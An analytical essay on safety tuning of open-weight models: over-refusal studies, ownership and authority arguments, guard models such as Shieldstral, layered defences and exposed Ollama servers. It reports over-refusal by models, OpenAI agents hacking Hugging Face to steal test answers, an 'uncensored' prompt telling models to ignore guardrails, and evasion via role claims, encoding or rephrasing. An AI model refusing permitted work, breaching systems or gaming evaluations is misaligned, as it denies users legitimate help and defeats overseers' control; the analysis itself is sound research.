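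Eric Hartford, who retrains open models so that they stop refusing, defended most of these premises in *Uncensored Models* (2023). Andrew Ng makes a similar argument about tools and their owners in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), a letter to readers of his AI newsletter. Neither man defends the legal minimum without exceptions. Hartford thinks a popular public chatbot should resist answering dangerous questions, and Ng wants models to refuse to help with clearly criminal acts or to give detailed directions for harming oneself or others.

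### Lawful requests and harmless requests

Hartford's examples of lawful use include a novelist who needs villains who torture and murder, and adults who want erotic role-play. Nobody else is obviously worse off if a model helps them. But Hartford also defends the person who asks how to build a bomb out of curiosity, arguing that asking is very different from building one and that the knowledge itself is legal. Whether it is legal depends on the country. In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence for someone to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist unless they have a reasonable excuse.

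The answer to a lawful question may still do harm. Legislators may leave dangerous information legal because a ban might catch chemists and students, or because the information is so hard to use that a ban seems unnecessary. An assistant that corrects its user's mistakes weakens the second reason by making the information easier to use. A defender of the argument can reply that legislators should then change the law, and that the legally required tuning would grow to match. This reply has some force, because a legislature weighs the interests of chemists and victims in public, while a company's safety team usually does so in private. It works better for a hosted service than for open weights, since a new law would not change the copies people already have.

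Defenders of premise 1 have better evidence when they turn to the harmless work that safety tuning obstructs.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal can affect ordinary requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a running program.

Researchers measure the problem with collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. Röttger and colleagues released an early one, XSTest, in 2023. It pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar form. OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts in ten categories, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) builds on that benchmark.

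The leading models now do well on the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they refused very few of the prompts in these tests. Jordan logged blocks by the providers' filters separately, so this result concerns the models' own refusals, the only kind that a downloaded model includes.

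For open-weight models, the broadest evidence comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They ran 21 of them on four collections of prompts and had two of the 21, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, classify each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Five of the models had these results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
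|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both measures. A publisher can therefore tune a model for safety without making it refuse a large share of harmless prompts.

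These results do not rule out a drawback to refusals. The models came from different teams, and a skilled team may do better on both measures, which could hide a trade-off that every team faces when it adds refusals to its own model. The models are also mostly small and date from 2025 or earlier. The second column is less reliable than the first because the two judging models often disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

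Refusals also get in the way of practical work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague advice that avoided the question as a refusal. The rate reached 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% overall, while Llama-3.3-70B, the only open-weight model tested, refused 6.6%. All three models are from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

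Students who explained that their requests were legitimate were refused more often. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the first group, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models associate such claims with attempts to trick them, since attackers make the same claims. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reports a similar effect in criminal law, where small models refused more often if the prompt invoked legal authority. An office can run these models on its own premises, which a lawyer with confidential files might well prefer.

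This evidence is strongest against training in a full usage policy, which forbids the most topics. It is much weaker support for training in only what the law requires, because nobody in the dispute wants a model to refuse the student or the lawyer, and a publisher could respond by training its refusals more precisely. To support premise 1, a defender needs an example of a lawful request that a model should answer even though it could do harm in the wrong hands.

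### The log analysis at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a case, as guardrails stopped the company's staff from analysing the attack with Claude. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's agents uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of the company's servers, then spent a weekend collecting credentials and moving through its internal systems. They left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack from this log, but it was full of working attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. In Campbell and colleagues' data, models refused no log-analysis requests, but those logs came from students and may have contained fewer working attack commands.

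The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype to test how well they could hack, and that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. The attacking models therefore had fewer refusals than the public versions, while the defenders ran into the full safeguards. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that this kind of asymmetry puts defenders at a disadvantage and will grow as open models improve.

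Ng treats the episode as proof that open models make defence easier. Hugging Face is more cautious. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

The case does count against releasing models trained on a typical commercial hacking policy. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 that way, the staff might have met a second refusal and had to look for an altered copy during the intrusion. A severe-harm list confined to mass-casualty weapons would not have caused this problem. But the case does not show that permissive weights help defenders more than attackers, who can download the same file. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by posing as defenders, which is why AI companies hesitate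 to relax their safeguards.

One alternative is to give approved defenders more access than the public gets. OpenAI does this through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and admitted Hugging Face to it after the attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that American companies should move towards such controlled access and keep their safeguards. Hugging Face could have avoided the refusals if it had joined in time. But members still have to send their logs to another company, and the provider decides who counts as a defender. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants all defenders to have powerful models, not "just a few selected ones."

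Approved access works poorly for open weights. A publisher could give vetted companies a version that doesn't refuse hacking requests, but a single leak would make that version public. Approved-access schemes still matter indirectly, because if they worked well, defenders would rely less on permissive downloads and would be harmed less if a publisher trained its model to refuse hacking requests.

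### A model as one's own tool

Hartford's argument for premise 2 is that it is his computer, and it should do what he wants. He can use his toaster, car, lighter and knife without being questioned, and he does not want a model to argue with him either. He accordingly tells readers that they are responsible for whatever they do with a model's output. Ng compares a model to a hammer. A hammer's maker can do only so much to make it safe, and whether it does good or harm depends mostly on who uses it, so Ng would rather emphasize responsible use. Astral Codex Ten extends the idea to politics, suggesting that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

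An owner's freedom normally does not include harming other people. Hartford and Ng do not deny this, but they would hold the person who misuses the tool responsible, whereas their opponents also want the maker to take precautions. Ordinary tools give both sides some support. The law requires many safety features, which fits the view that makers need only meet the legal minimum. But manufacturers also add features the law doesn't require, and a buyer still fully owns a saw that comes with such a blade guard. How much a maker should do presumably depends on how much the tool could harm others.

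The comparison with a hammer is imperfect because a model can supply a plan, while a hammer only helps its owner carry one out. A better hammer does not make someone who knows nothing about poisons more dangerous, but a model that explains each step may. A model is more like a hired expert, and people do not usually think that paying an expert entitles them to every answer the expert could lawfully give.

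The complaint about refusals is also weaker when people own their copy of a model, because they can remove the refusals or find a copy altered to remove them. Peter Garraghan of Mindgard told CBS News that every open-weight model has such an altered copy. If he is right, the publisher's choices do little to limit an owner's freedom.

Defenders can answer that defaults matter because most people never change them. Retraining takes skill and money, and a stranger's altered copy may work less well or contain something worse than refusals. This gives publishers a good reason to avoid clumsy refusals, but it is weaker as an objection in principle, because a nuisance that the owner may remove is not much like control by someone else. Defenders who give this answer also concede that safety tuning affects what most users do, so they can't then dismiss it as useless against misuse.

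Premise 2 also covers fewer people than it seems to, because most users of the largest open-weight models reach them through a host. These users are like customers, and Hartford's argument about his own computer does not entitle them to an unrestricted service. His exception for public chatbots suggests that a host may restrict what it offers. The ownership argument is strongest for the smaller models that people run at home.

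### What a company may decide for its users

Premise 3 is about authority. Voters choose legislators and courts review their laws, but nobody elected the people who write a usage policy. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, looked at the policies and behaviour of eight major models.

Its researchers sent each model the same 64 lawful prompts on disputed public questions, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in professional women's tournaments and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Twenty-four prompts asked for the arguments behind a position, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The researchers counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal. xAI's Grok 4 accepted every prompt, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 accepted 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 80%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 73%, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 53%.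 Claude supplied every set of arguments but only 58% of the Facebook posts.

These results date from August and September 2025, and each model was given each prompt only once, in English. The change over time may be more informative than the ranking of models. In a smaller test in February 2024, Anthropic's model accepted 36% of prompts and Google's 46%, compared with 73% and 91% in 2025. Companies can evidently reduce such refusals a great deal when they decide to.

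The written policies did worse. Seven of the eight companies had rules on hate speech, but none explained what legitimate aim the rules served. Only Mistral, a French company, specified precisely which groups its rule protected. DeepSeek prohibited content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". A user refused under such a rule cannot tell whether the refusal reflects a considered judgement about harm, a political preference or an accident of training.

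Yet The Future of Free Speech does not conclude that companies should adopt only the safeguards the law requires. It calls safeguards "both natural and necessary" and asks whether they are clear and proportionate. Its standard comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, which requires any restriction on speech to rest on a clear public rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting public health or other people's rights, and go no further than that aim requires. The treaty binds states, and the think tank applies it to companies only as guidance. A published rule against helping to make biological weapons would easily meet this standard, even where no law required the rule, but a ban on "offensive" content would not.

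This is more plausible than premise 3 as stated. A company needs a mandate to govern people, but not to decide what to make, and novelists and toolmakers make similar decisions all the time. The worry about authority becomes serious when a few companies supply the models that nearly everybody uses, because their preferences then start to work like public rules. Open weights make that less likely. A writer who finds one model too restrictive can download another, and each new permissive model makes the refusals in the rest less of a burden.

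### Law as a common standard

Hartford's case for pluralism supports premise 4. Many open models in 2023 were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and he observed, without giving measurements, that they had picked up American popular culture, respect for American law, and a liberal and progressive bias. He argues that no single set of values is correct for a model, and that even if one were, OpenAI's would have no special claim to be it. In his view, Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own.

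Some of Al Hasan and Biswas's results suggest that the problem goes beyond politics. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. When one prompt expressed pride in being Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Meta presumably wanted to protect these groups from abuse, but the refusals made its models less useful to their members.

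Pluralism does not by itself justify tuning models only to the legal minimum, however. A religious school may want a model that refuses far more than the law requires. If every community should have the model it wants, there will be many differently tuned models, many of them strict. Hartford answers that communities need an untuned model to build on, but this is an argument about where safeguards should be added. It gives a publisher a reason to offer a minimal version, but not to offer only that version.

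People also agree less about law than premise 4 implies. The Future of Free Speech scored six jurisdictions on how well their rules protect free expression in generative AI, with scores ranging from 12% for China to 93.8% for the United States. People who live under a censorship law may never have agreed to it.

Such laws may already affect models used elsewhere. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked them for material, such as flyers and poems, criticizing governments that permit criticism and governments that restrict it. The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The Oversight Board suggests that the models may be spreading restrictions that governments imposed. The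 gap alone does not establish this, because developers could have trained their models to be careful about countries where criticism is dangerous.

The evidence on Chinese models is easier to interpret. In the think tank's test, only Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused to provide arguments for a position, and all their refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers ran Qwen3 on a Google platform rather than Alibaba's, so its refusals probably came from the weights and also affected users abroad.

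A defender could restrict premise 4 to the laws of democracies, or to laws compatible with human rights. That is sensible, but it uses a standard other than law to decide which laws count. If such a standard can justify removing refusals that a law requires, it is hard to explain why it could never justify adding a few that no law requires.

Even in a democracy, agreeing on a law doesn't settle how people should behave. Citizens may want the state to leave some conduct unpunished because they don't trust the police to handle it, yet still expect decent people not to help with it. A publisher who includes only the safety tuning the law requires has taken the view that a model should help with whatever the state permits.

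### Hermes 4 as a near-minimal model

The American company Nous Research wanted few refusals from Hermes 4, its family of open-weight models. It trained the two larger versions from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest from Alibaba's Qwen3. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the models "neutrally aligned" without defining the phrase. Judging from the report's description, it seems to mean that the models follow the user's framing instead of a policy of their own. Hermes 4 tended to stay in character in fictional scenes, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 often interrupted to say they were AI. Hermes 4 also adapted to persona instructions more readily than other models.

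Nous wrote a test called RefusalBench to measure refusals. It has 166 prompts, in 32 categories, that leading models usually refuse. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 judges whether each reply is a refusal. A model scores by answering in 29 categories and by refusing in the other three, which cover harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

A high score therefore means few refusals in most categories, though readers can easily mistake the score for a refusal rate. The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned at length before answering and 43.2 when it did not. Grok 4 scored 51.3, Llama 3.1 405B 21.7, GPT-5 11.34, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 5.60. If the prompts were spread evenly over the categories, a model that refused everything would score about 9 and one that answered everything about 91. Hermes 4 scored well below the top of that range and still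 refused many of the prompts, perhaps because it inherited refusals from Llama or from the models that generated its training data.

The scores also combine the three categories where Nous wants Hermes 4 to refuse with the others, so they do not show how reliably it refuses in those three. They do not separate lawful requests from unlawful ones, or harmless requests from dangerous ones. Nous chose the categories because other companies' models refuse them, and a model could gain points for helping either a novelist or a poisoner.

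This kind of neutrality is itself a choice of values. When a user's wishes conflict with a third party's interests, a model that follows the user's framing usually favours the user. A model can also take sides without refusing anything. The Future of Free Speech found that outright refusals had become rare, but saw modest evidence of models supplying arguments against the position they were asked to support. Hartford wants to remove biased answers as well as refusals, but a reader commented on his essay that whoever decides which answers are biased will introduce their own bias.

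The three inverted categories are also a choice, and Nous did not take them from a statute. Hardly any law requires a publisher to train a text model to refuse questions about suicide, and a list of severe harms limited to mass-casualty weapons would leave out all three categories. Ng would have models refuse to give directions for harming other people, which could include directions for a weapon, while Nous does not reward refusals about weapons. Both want models to refuse much less than they do now, but still ask for some refusals that the law does not require.

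## Whether safeguards belong in the model or in the application

People can favor releasing an unrestricted model for engineering reasons even if they think users have no right to one. Whether an answer does harm often depends on who asks and why. A deployer knows something about its users, but the publisher finished training the model months earlier and knows nothing about them. On this view, the publisher should supply a model that does what it is told, and each deployer should add the restrictions that suit its own users.

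Unlike Hartford's argument from ownership, this one works only if deployers add the safeguards that the publisher leaves out.

### Mensch's defence of Mistral 7B

In autumn 2023 the French company Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, with open weights. Critics objected because the model would explain in detail how to make a bomb, which Llama, ChatGPT and Bard refused to do. Mistral co-founder Arthur Mensch replied at a conference that October. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best way to make a model safe was to build one that can answer any prompt and then instruct it about what it may answer. He described Mistral's models as a tool, "almost as a programming language", which people can use to write malware or ordinary software. In his view, whoever makes the application is responsible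 for distributing AI safely.

The comparison with a programming language is fair for much of what people ask of a model. A programming language handles a file-encrypting program the same way whether it is a backup tool or ransomware, and nobody expects the language to refuse. But most people use programming languages only through software that an application maker has built. One version of Mistral 7B already followed instructions, so anyone who downloaded it could question it directly, with no application maker in between.

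Mensch also conceded that companies like his should give developers the tools to put guardrails on models. That makes the publisher responsible for providing the tools, even if the refusals are someone else's job. In 2023 Mistral had little to offer. It stated on the model's download page that the model had no moderation mechanisms, and it invited the community to help work some out. Deployers received Mistral's own tools for restricting the model about a year after they received the unrestricted model.

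### What a model cannot know about a request

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defended the argument from context more fully in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse to write emails in general, including a lot of marketing.

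They make similar points about biology and disinformation. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. In all these cases, no one has to trick or retrain the model, because the request reveals only part of the plan and looks innocent.

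This is a stronger claim than Mensch's, and it partly undermines his position. The maker of a general email assistant doesn't see the page behind the link either. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences further away, where attacks arrive. To stop phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which work equally well on emails that people write themselves. A deployer has a real advantage over the publisher when its product has a narrow purpose or its users log in under known identities, but only a small one when the product is a chatbot for everyone.

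Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend releasing models with no refusals either. They say that aligning models is not useless, and they name material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first gave intimate images of adults as another example, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot check consent. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade-off, because it hinders legitimate users much less than a refusal to write emails would.

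Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. The remaining question is how to recognise an exception, and one reasonable test is whether any plausible context would change the right answer. The right answer to a request for a phishing-style email usually depends on context, but no plausible context would justify producing a sexual image of a child, so the deployer's extra knowledge doesn't help and the model's publisher can decide as well as anyone. A complete plan for a mass-casualty weapon also seems to be an exception, though the separate laboratory questions that lead up to it are not. The argument from context therefore leaves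 room for a severe-harm list, provided that the list covers open requests for the weapon and not all the surrounding science.

### Mistral's tools since 2023

In November 2024, Mistral began to supply what Mensch had promised. It released the moderation service it used in its own chatbot, Le Chat, which sorts text into nine categories. Mistral (2024) called system-level guardrails "critical to protecting downstream deployments" and noted that what counts as undesirable depends heavily on context.

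Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists the eleven categories the service had by 2026, including self-harm, criminal content, detailed medical advice and attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions. The service scores each request from 0 to 1 in every category, and the deployer sets the score at which the service blocks a request. Setting a category's threshold to 1 switches that category off, so a hospital can permit medical advice while staying strict about sexual content. Mistral reports that, depending on the category, the service caught 70% to 100% of the violations in its internal test set (recall), and 80% to 100% of the items it flagged were violations (precision).

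These built-in guardrails check only the request, before it reaches the model, and they apply only on Mistral's own service, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them. Mistral partly addressed this in August 2026 with Shieldstral, a guard model that anyone can download and run alongside another model.

OpenAI also publishes guard models, but it trains more safety behavior into the weights, so its open-weight gpt-oss models follow the company's safety policies by default. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) still warns that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models. Publishers can evidently offer good external tools with either approach to tuning. These tools make it easier to leave refusals out of a model, but they are a reason to do so only if deployers use them.

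### How a guard model applies a written policy

An older kind of filter learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It never sees the rules those people were following, so a deployer who wants different rules has to collect new examples and train it again. Newer guard models read the rules each time they run. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) and the accompanying *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

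1. The deployer writes a policy containing instructions, definitions, descriptions of what does and does not break the rule, and a few examples close to the line. Early testing favoured policies of 400 to 600 tokens, a token being a word or part of one.
2. The deployer's software sends the guard model the policy and the content to check, which may be a request, an answer or a whole conversation.
3. The guard model reasons through the policy in text that the deployer can inspect, then gives its verdict in the form the policy asked for, such as a 0 or a 1 with the number of the rule.
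4. The software acts on the verdict. It may block the message, replace it, pass it to a person or do nothing, because OpenAI leaves that choice to the deployer.

Shieldstral skips the written reasoning. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes an input with three parts: an instruction that sets the context and the degree of strictness, one yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content itself. The model then assigns a number to each possible next word. The software takes the numbers for "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a score:

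s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0, the score is about 0.88. The software flags anything above 0.5 unless the deployer picks another threshold. Each question covers one policy, so a deployer with six detailed policies has to either run the model six times on every message or ask one broad question and accept a coarser answer.

Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), compares the two models using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only when both are perfect. One test uses categories absent from Shieldstral's training and pairs each violation with a near miss, such as a text about violence with a text about kidnapping.

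| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 21 billion | 3 billion |
| Output | Reasoning, then a verdict | One word, with a score |
| Average F1 on standard text tests | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| F1 on unfamiliar policies | 94.1% | 91.3% |

Mistral designed the second test, but its model ranked second, so the design probably did not favour it much. The extra reasoning seems to help with unfamiliar rules, but it makes the check much slower.

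OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also reports far lower scores, 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller, on an internal test that gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. If there were seven policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time on each policy would get all seven right only about 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on each one is unknown, but it could be quite high. OpenAI also concedes that a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

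The cost of running a guard model varies a great deal. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives a memory requirement of about 8 gigabytes, which many gaming computers have on their graphics cards. OpenAI's larger guard model needs an H100, an expensive data-centre chip, according to *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. To save computing power in its own products, OpenAI uses small filters to pick out the messages that need a slower check. It sometimes finishes that check after the user has started to see the answer. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of the total computing power in some of its launches. A large company can afford that, but a volunteer with a free app may not be able to.

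External safeguards also cause over-refusal. On a validation set built like the test of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral caught 85.7% of violations, and 92.0% of the items it flagged were violations. These figures and the make-up of the set imply that it also flagged about one in eight of the items that did not break the rule in question. Those items were near misses by design, and ordinary messages would set off far fewer false alarms. With a guard model, a deployer can correct such errors by rewriting a paragraph, whereas correcting a refusal in the weights means retraining the model.

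### One set of weights, three deployers

Suppose that a hospital, a malware analyst and a companion app for teenagers all run the same open-weight model, which has hardly any refusals. The hospital offers it only to clinicians, who sign in with staff accounts. The analyst works alone on an isolated machine. The app chats with thousands of 15-year-olds. Their policies might treat four requests like this:

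| Request | Hospital | Malware analyst | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overdose threshold of a common allergy drug | Allow | No rule needed | Block, and point to poison control |
| The commands hidden in a malicious file | Block as outside the tool's purpose | Allow | Block |
| A romantic role-play | Block as outside the tool's purpose | No rule needed | Block |
| Why a viral overdose challenge is dangerous | Allow | No rule needed | Allow |

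The app's developers can start from existing rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, including ones on romantic role-play and dangerous challenges. The policy on challenges allows a question about why taking too much of the allergy drug Benadryl is dangerous, but forbids encouragement or instructions. If a teenager asks how many tablets the challenge requires, the app sends the message and the policy to the guard model, receives a verdict of "invalid", and shows a prepared reply with emergency advice, without passing the question to the main model. If a message is allowed through, the app can check the main model's answer in the same way before displaying it.

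Suppose the publisher had trained the teenagers' policy into the weights. The app would work much as before, but the clinicians could no longer get the overdose threshold, and no filter could restore it, because a filter can only block what the model produces. The best part of the engineering case is that a deployer can easily add a restriction to a permissive model, but removing one from a strict model takes retraining. Publishers can reduce this problem by training a model to refuse less when a deployer's standing instructions describe a professional setting. That may not work reliably, since the models Campbell and colleagues tested refused more often when students explained that they were authorised.

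The example supports leaving out refusals about drug doses, malicious files and romance, but not all refusals. None of the three deployers wants the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, so a publisher could train it to refuse that request without hindering their work, as long as the hospital's toxicologists could still ask how to treat a victim.

The companion app also shows a limit of filters. OpenAI's policies classify content, but some of the harm in such a product may build up over months as a teenager comes to depend on it. Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of everyone.AI, which advised OpenAI, calls content policies an important first step. Her organisation has written a separate policy on exclusivity and overreliance. A guard model can flag a clingy message, but a publisher or modifier would have to train the main model further to make it less sycophantic.

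### Whether deployers add safeguards

The engineering case depends on real deployers being reasonably like the conscientious ones in this example, and there is little evidence that they are. OpenAI reports that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which leaves gaps in some products and overly broad filtering in others. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, another of OpenAI's advisers, says that developers are often "starting from scratch". These remarks accompanied the launch of a product meant to solve the problem, but they are plausible. Deployers understand their users better than the publisher does, but many know less about writing safety rules.

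The security companies SentinelOne and Censys collected the largest body of data, which SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes in *Silent Brothers*. The companies scanned the internet for publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. In 293 days they found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Many required no password. Nearly half offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software.

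The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, in roughly a quarter of the deployments. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2026). That is about 2% of all the deployments they observed, but the true share could be higher because some of the prompts they could not read could also enable harm. At least 201 of the computers used a standard "uncensored" prompt that told the model to ignore its guardrails.

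For the premise about deployers, outsiders' direct access to these models matters more than the 7.5% figure. That figure counts prompts that might invite harm, so the other 92.5% can include models with no safeguards, such as one on an unfiltered server used for homework help. Even if the owner had built an app with a careful filter, a stranger could bypass it and would meet only the refusals in the weights. Llama was the most common family of models on these servers, so many such strangers presumably encountered only whatever refusals Meta had trained in.

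Exposed servers, however, are a poor sample of all deployments. Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting, so the scan found only servers whose owners had changed it, by mistake or on purpose. It missed every private installation, every company server behind a login and every commercial host with its own filters. People who leave a server open to the world are probably less careful than average about other safeguards too. Many of the servers also hardly operated. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while 13% produced nearly 76% of the observations. The scan shows that tens of thousands of deployments lacked effective outside controls, but we can't use it to estimate what fraction of deployers behave this way. A fairer test would send the same harmful requests to a random sample of products built on open weights.

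Even if deployers added adequate safeguards on average, their incentives would still differ. A hospital has good reasons to add safeguards because it must protect patients and satisfy regulators. Someone who sets up a model to write scam messages is also a deployer, and has every reason not to add them. The engineering case for putting safeguards in the application is strongest for deployers who want to prevent harm and need flexible tools to do it, but those safeguards offer no protection when the deployer is the source of the harm.

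### Why two layers can beat one

Since some deployers will add a filter and others will not, a publisher might train in refusals as a second line of defence. The benefit is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that safety tuning stops 80% of harmful requests and a deployer's filter stops 90%. The 90% is within the range that Mistral reports for its hosted service, but both numbers are only illustrations. If the two fail independently, then of 1,000 harmful requests 200 get past the tuning, and 20 of those get past the filter as well. The share of harmful requests that receive an answer is then:

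| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 100% | 10% |
| Safety tuning | 20% | 2% |

Tuning makes more difference where there is no filter. Suppose that a filter screens nine-tenths of harmful requests. Without tuning, 19% of all harmful requests succeed, and more than half of those come from the unfiltered tenth. With tuning, 3.8% succeed. So a publisher who expects most deployers to be careful still has some reason to tune the model for the rest.

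It is optimistic to assume that the two layers fail independently, because requests that fool a model often fool a filter too. The exact share of requests that pass both layers is the share that pass the tuning, multiplied by the share of those that then pass the filter. If the filter catches only 60% of the 200 requests that got past the tuning, 80 succeed, or 8% of the original thousand, even though the filter may still catch 90% of harmful requests overall. In the worst case, every request that the filter misses also gets past the tuning, so 10% succeed, the same as with the filter alone.

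There are good reasons to expect a model's safety tuning and a separate guard model to fail on some of the same requests. Mistral's download page for *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* warns that the guard model is less reliable on encoded or transliterated text and very long documents, and that its reliability varies by language. Safety tuning may well have the same weaknesses, especially if its training examples were mostly in plain English. OpenAI's guard models are retrained versions of gpt-oss, so a deployer who uses one to monitor gpt-oss has two layers with a common origin. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email is an extreme case, since neither layer can detect what is wrong with it. A deployer who wants failures to be more independent could choose a guard model from another publisher, or look across a whole account for suspicious patterns that don't show up in a single request.

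Repeated attempts also make the protection weaker. At a 2% success rate per attempt, and if the attempts are independent, someone who rephrases a request 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A deployer can notice the repeated attempts and close the account, but training refusals into the weights provides no way to track attempts across separate conversations.

A second layer also blocks more harmless requests. If the tuning wrongly refuses 3% of them and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the remainder, users lose almost 5% in all. Neither layer has to be in the weights, however. A defender of minimal tuning can recommend one filter for requests and another for answers, which would let through the same 2% of harmful requests if they stop 80% and 90% independently. This is a good reply for a hospital, which can install both filters and adjust them separately.

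### Running the weights alone

The reply fails for a person who runs a model at home, because there is no separate deployer to write a policy, watch the account or run a guard model. Mensch makes the application maker responsible for restricting the model, and the closest equivalent here is the developer of a program such as Ollama.

The user could add a second layer. Shieldstral is small enough that volunteers have converted it to run on a phone, as litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B* shows. A parent might install it on a family computer, or a cautious person might want a warning before reading something disturbing. But someone who wants help with a crime won't install a filter against it, and someone in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to have set one up. Developers of programs that run models could include a guard model and switch it on by default. This would cover people who never change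 their settings, but it would take up memory that the main model could use, and the user could turn it off. Without such a default, a person at home has only the refusals that the publisher trained into the weights.

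## Whether safety tuning matters when users can remove it

People who run a model themselves can also remove its refusals. Removal is quick and inexpensive, and many people download a copy that someone else has altered. Critics of safety tuning conclude that it is futile because anyone set on causing harm will remove the refusals. In their view, broad tuning mainly burdens honest users, so a publisher has little reason to do more than the law requires.

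This argument is about results, so it depends on who actually removes refusals and what the rest would have done without them.

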